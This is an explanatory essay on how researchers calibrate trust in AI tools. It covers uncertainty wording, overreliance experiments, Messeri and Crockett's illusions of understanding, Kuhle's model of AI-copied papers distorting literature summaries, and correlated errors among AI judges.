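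Steyvers and colleagues studied a method that matches the wording of each answer to the model's internal confidence. An answer would begin with "I am not sure" when the model gave it a low probability and "I am sure" when it gave it a high one. They simulated the method using ratings they had already collected of answers with all three levels of certainty, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

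People's own answers did not improve, because they had no other source to consult. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Honest wording about uncertainty would probably help researchers more, because a researcher who reads "I am not sure" can open the cited paper or ask a colleague. But a model will sometimes express uncertainty about a correct answer, and some users will then reject the answer or spend time checking it.

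*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment on general fact-checking, compared people who judged claims using passages from a search with people who used an AI's explanation. Those who read only the explanation were less confident than those who read the passages, whether their verdict was right or wrong. This would reduce overconfidence in wrong verdicts but also make people doubt right ones.

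Software can also require people to think before they accept an answer. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such requirements reduced overreliance on AI, although people found them less useful than easier designs. Researchers may therefore avoid the tools that protect them best, or click through the protections. A user of CoSLR can pass a checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, stronger checks where an error would do the most damage, such as making the user open a cited source or confirm particular claims before continuing.

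AI4OSN takes a gentler approach by having users label posts themselves before they see the AI's labels. This may have helped participants keep their own opinions, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's labels first. Keeping their own labels was probably sensible when the AI agreed with users about as often as expected by chance. With a much better model, users who changed only 16% of disputed labels might be trusting it too little.

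None of these studies tested whether training improves calibration. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that general warnings may not be enough, since every student in the first experiment read that the adviser might be wrong. Training would give researchers the feedback they usually lack if it had them judge each of a tool's answers to questions in their own field and then showed them which were right.

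### Academics, current tools and real tasks

None of these studies measured both academics' trust in a current tool and the tool's accuracy on the same real tasks. Jones and colleagues knew exactly how accurate their AI was because they chose when it would be wrong, but their participants were students and members of the public. The studies of CoSLR and AI4OSN included researchers but did not independently measure the tools' accuracy.

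Such a study wouldn't need to be very large. For example, 50 researchers could each use a current tool to summarise 20 papers for a project they were already working on. For each summary, they would estimate the probability that it was accurate and decide whether to use it as it stood, check it or discard it. Experts who hadn't seen these judgements would then compare all 1,000 summaries with the papers.

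The results would show how well calibrated the researchers were on average and how much resolution they had. The investigators could also count how many inaccurate summaries the researchers had used unchecked and how many accurate ones they had thrown away. The study would mainly require the experts' time, perhaps half an hour per summary, or about 500 hours in total. The scientists who judged peer reviews for Kim and colleagues spent nearly as long.

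## Arguments that accurate tools can still mislead researchers

Researchers could know exactly how often a tool is right and still draw wrong conclusions from using it. They might overestimate how well they understand their subject, or treat several papers containing the same AI error as independent evidence. These arguments are mostly theoretical, and there is little direct evidence about working researchers.

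### Messeri and Crockett's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a cognitive psychologist. The paper begins by identifying four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads and summarises the literature. A Surrogate supplies simulated data, such as answers from imaginary survey participants. A Quant analyses datasets too large for people to handle, and an Arbiter judges papers and proposals.

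Scientists may trust AI tools as they trust expert colleagues, because the tools seem able to overcome human limits and biases. But people easily mistake a colleague's understanding for their own, and they may do the same with an AI's. AI also makes some kinds of research faster and cheaper, so those kinds crowd out others. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Researchers who think they understand more than they do may not notice that their field has narrowed.

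| Step in the argument | Does it require the tool to make errors? |
|---|---|
| Scientists trust AI because it seems to overcome human limits | No |
| Users mistake the tool's knowledge for their own | No |
| Cheap AI-assisted research crowds out other research | No |
| Science neglects questions that don't suit AI | No |
| One mistake spreads widely because many researchers use the same tool | Yes |
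| A tool seems to represent everyone's views but doesn't | Usually, because it misrepresents some people |

Messeri and Crockett therefore think that better models won't remove the risk, and that more humanlike ones may increase it. They don't oppose all use of AI. For example, they consider the risk low when researchers use it to write code they could have written themselves.

### Mistaking prediction for understanding

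AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A biologist who uses it can know the shape without knowing why the protein folds that way. If she thinks she understands why, she has what psychologists call an illusion of explanatory depth. She may be too confident about what the protein would do in conditions AlphaFold2 doesn't cover.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning only that scientists understood it. In other experiments, searching the internet inflated people's estimates of their own knowledge. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared several AI assistant designs in a study of 85 people. Participants who used a standard assistant felt they understood the material well but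 learned the least, while those who received guided hints learned the most.

None of these experiments tested scientists working in their own fields, and Messeri and Crockett call it an open question whether expertise protects people from the illusion.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a result should be judged by whether it is correct, new and useful, and that people can check all three without deciding whether an AI understands anything. This argument is convincing when a laboratory can confirm a protein's shape, but less so when the research aims to explain why proteins fold.

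Individual scientists may also not need to understand everything. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, a reply to a different article on scientists' overconfidence, objects to treating individual limitations as failures of the whole system. For instance, a biologist could ask a biophysicist about protein folding. But that works only if some people still study folding, which a research monoculture would make less likely.

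### Mistaking a narrow search for a complete one

A psychologist who studies loneliness with simulated participants could try out thousands of survey questions in an afternoon, but could not observe how lonely people behave at a party. If she came to think her surveys covered every important question about loneliness, she would have an illusion of exploratory breadth. Messeri and Crockett cite the precedent of online studies. When these became popular in the social sciences, researchers began to rely more on what people said about themselves and less on observing their behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online.

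*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to test when this kind of narrowing does harm. In it, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no choices about how to tackle a problem. In each round, a team copies a more successful neighbour, tries a change of its own or asks an AI, which can advise on ten of the choices. The simplest AI tells every team to copy those ten choices from the team currently doing best.

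This advice reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. Teams that used AI moderately still often found better solutions than teams without it, provided the ten choices the AI covered depended little on the other ten. When the two sets of choices were closely linked, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use left the teams worse off. In drug research, for example, a method of analysis that suits one team's patients may not suit another's.

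An AI that tailored its advice to each team helped in a much wider range of conditions, and at low levels of use it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. That AI was unrealistically good because it always identified the single change that would help a team most, but a version that sometimes erred did only slightly worse. The simulation can't show how often real research resembles these conditions, but it suggests that uniform advice is a bigger problem than AI itself and that losing diversity isn't always harmful.

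### Mistaking one standpoint for all of them

Messeri and Crockett's third concern is an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. Simulated participants are the clearest example. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* describes a study that used ChatGPT to simulate participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. In the simulation, 75% of participants gave shocks of 300 volts or more, similar to the human result. But ChatGPT's training data almost certainly included descriptions of this famous experiment, so the match is weak evidence of how people would behave in a new one.

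*Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) argues that simulated participants reflect the best-documented populations, and that literature tools neglect works that are poorly indexed or not in English. It mentions a simulation that scored 85% at reproducing people's answers to a large American survey. An average like this can hide large differences between groups. A simulation that matched 87% of answers from nine-tenths of the population and only 67% from the rest would also average 85%.

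Researchers can look for this fault by testing a simulation on each group separately, so better tools could reduce it. Messeri and Crockett stress that human scientists have standpoints too. They argue that scientists once mistook their shared outlook for neutrality because most came from similar backgrounds. They worry that AI will replace many human viewpoints with a few built into widely used tools. That is less likely if researchers use AI alongside colleagues rather than instead of them.

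### When one AI writes part of a literature

If many authors use the same AI, its mistakes could also affect summaries of their whole field. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) shows how this could happen with a mathematical model of a very large number of papers on a question with two possible answers. A share *s* of the papers simply repeat one AI's answer. The other authors work carefully, and each of their papers is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half. Their errors are independent of each other and of the AI's. An AI summary then reports the answer that most papers give.

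The summary is right whenever the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be correct. If *s* is the share of papers that are not careful and *q* is the share of careful papers that are right, correct papers then make up (1 − *s*)*q* of the literature. The summary is right only if this is more than 1/2, so *s* must be less than 1 − 1/(2*q*). For example, if careful papers are right 80% of the time, *s* must be below 37.5%.

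Suppose 1,000 papers address a question that the AI gets wrong, and a summary reports the majority answer. Papers that study the question carefully instead of copying the AI are right about 80% of the time. If 300 papers copy the AI, about 560 of the other 700 are right, so the correct answer wins by 560 to 440. If 400 papers copy it, only about 480 are right, and the wrong answer wins by 520 to 480. If the AI is right on 90% of questions, the summary's error rate rises from almost zero to 10% once enough papers copy the AI to make its wrong answers the majority, and everyone who uses the summary makes the same mistakes.

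The threshold is lower in fields where careful work is less reliable. If careful papers are right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to about 17%.

The share of copied papers can also pass the threshold without any more authors copying. In Kuhle's model, making writing easier mostly benefits authors who do no independent work, because writing is their only work. If a fifth of authors copy the AI, and independent work takes as much effort as writing, copied papers make up 33% of the literature. If writing then takes half the effort, their share rises to 43%.

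The danger is smaller if authors who use AI sometimes reach their own conclusions. If AI-written papers adopt the AI's answer half the time and are otherwise as reliable as careful ones, the threshold doubles to 75%. If 400 of 1,000 papers were written this way, about 640 of the 1,000 would be right even when the AI was wrong.

Using different AIs would also help if their errors were independent. Suppose two tools are each right 90% of the time, and 200 papers copy each one. When only one tool is wrong, about 680 papers are still right, so the summary fails only when both tools are wrong. With independent errors, that happens on 1% of questions, compared with 10% for a single tool. If each tool were also wrong on half of the questions that the other got wrong, the summary would fail on 5%.

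AI peer review could cause the same failure even if people wrote every paper. Suppose the AI is wrong, and it accepts all the papers that agree with it but only 20% of those that don't. Of 1,000 careful papers, the 200 wrong ones and about 160 of the 800 right ones would get through, so a summary of the accepted papers would be wrong. Kuhle suggests that summaries should draw on unreviewed preprints. This avoids the AI reviewer's bias, but it doesn't help if too many of the preprints copy the AI.

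Kuhle provides no data on how many papers adopt an AI's answer without independent work. Estimates of how much scientific text AI helped write would overstate that number, because they include authors who used AI only to correct their English. Kuhle's model also treats a summary as a simple count, whereas a good summary would give a large trial more weight than a small one. The model errs in the opposite direction as well, because careful papers often share data and methods, which makes their errors less independent than Kuhle assumes.

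A summary would be safer if it reported how the papers divided. In the example with 400 copied papers, about 88% of the literature agrees when the AI is right, but only 52% when it is wrong. A reader who saw the 52% would know not to treat the question as settled.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Researchers sometimes check an AI's answer by asking another AI. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

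Suppose two tools are each right 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, the answers they agreed on would be right more than 99% of the time. If they shared errors as often as the tools in this test, those answers would be right only about 95% of the time. Agreement from a second tool would then reduce the risk of error by about a third instead of nine-tenths.

Choosing a tool from another company may not solve the problem. On the same test, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of Google's models with each other (0.40). The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of smaller, freely available models (0.07), but the smaller models were also much less accurate.

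*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine somewhat older models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In one test, the models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

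A second AI can still help find problems, since different models found different planted errors in Litvak's test. If two tools disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong.

Agreement between a tool and the literature can be weak evidence if they share a source. Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot whether a therapy works, and then finds five recent papers that give the same answer. If all five authors took their answer from that chatbot, she has one source instead of six. She has a similar problem if the chatbot and the five authors all relied on the same older paper. She would learn more from evidence that depends on neither the chatbot nor the older paper, such as a new trial.

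### Telescopes, software and colleagues

Scientists have long relied on instruments they didn't fully understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnified. Alchemists used litmus to test acidity centuries before modern chemistry. Relying on these instruments was reasonable because a stable physical process connected each one to what it measured, and experience had shown when it worked.

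Scientific software is reliable because experts can check how it works, even when its users can't. A biologist may not know how a statistics program fits a regression, for example, but a statistician does. Boge distinguishes a process whose important details a particular person can't know from one whose important details nobody can know. A large neural network may be opaque to everyone, while ordinary statistical software is opaque at most to its user.

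When researchers rely on a colleague's claim, they assume that someone has good reasons for it. A physicist who can't follow a proof can still accept the theorem because mathematicians have checked it. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere" and argued that it must end with someone who has the evidence.

Duede concludes that none of these justifications fully applies to neural networks. No physical process guarantees their answers, people can't inspect the rules they have learned, and good test results may not carry over to unusual cases. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but on new grounds, which might include experiments on the networks.

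Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists depend on colleagues they can hold accountable, and that opaque AI doesn't fit into such relationships. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and found it reliable for the purpose at hand, and that those researchers can then be held accountable for the tests.

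Ortmann's standard is sensible, but it is much easier to meet for AlphaFold2 than for a chatbot. AlphaFold2 has a well-defined task, and scientists can compare its predictions with experimentally determined protein structures. A chatbot has many uses, and its maker can replace the model at any time. Good summaries of drug trials would be weak evidence that it can summarize medieval history well. If researchers check its answers against literature it helped to write, they may also miss its errors.

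Even thorough testing wouldn't answer all of Messeri and Crockett's concerns, because a reliable tool can still draw researchers towards the questions it suits. They accept that any new tool can do this, but think AI is riskier because scientists could use it at every stage of research. Crockett told Scientific American that it may become necessary to protect resources for research that AI can't do.
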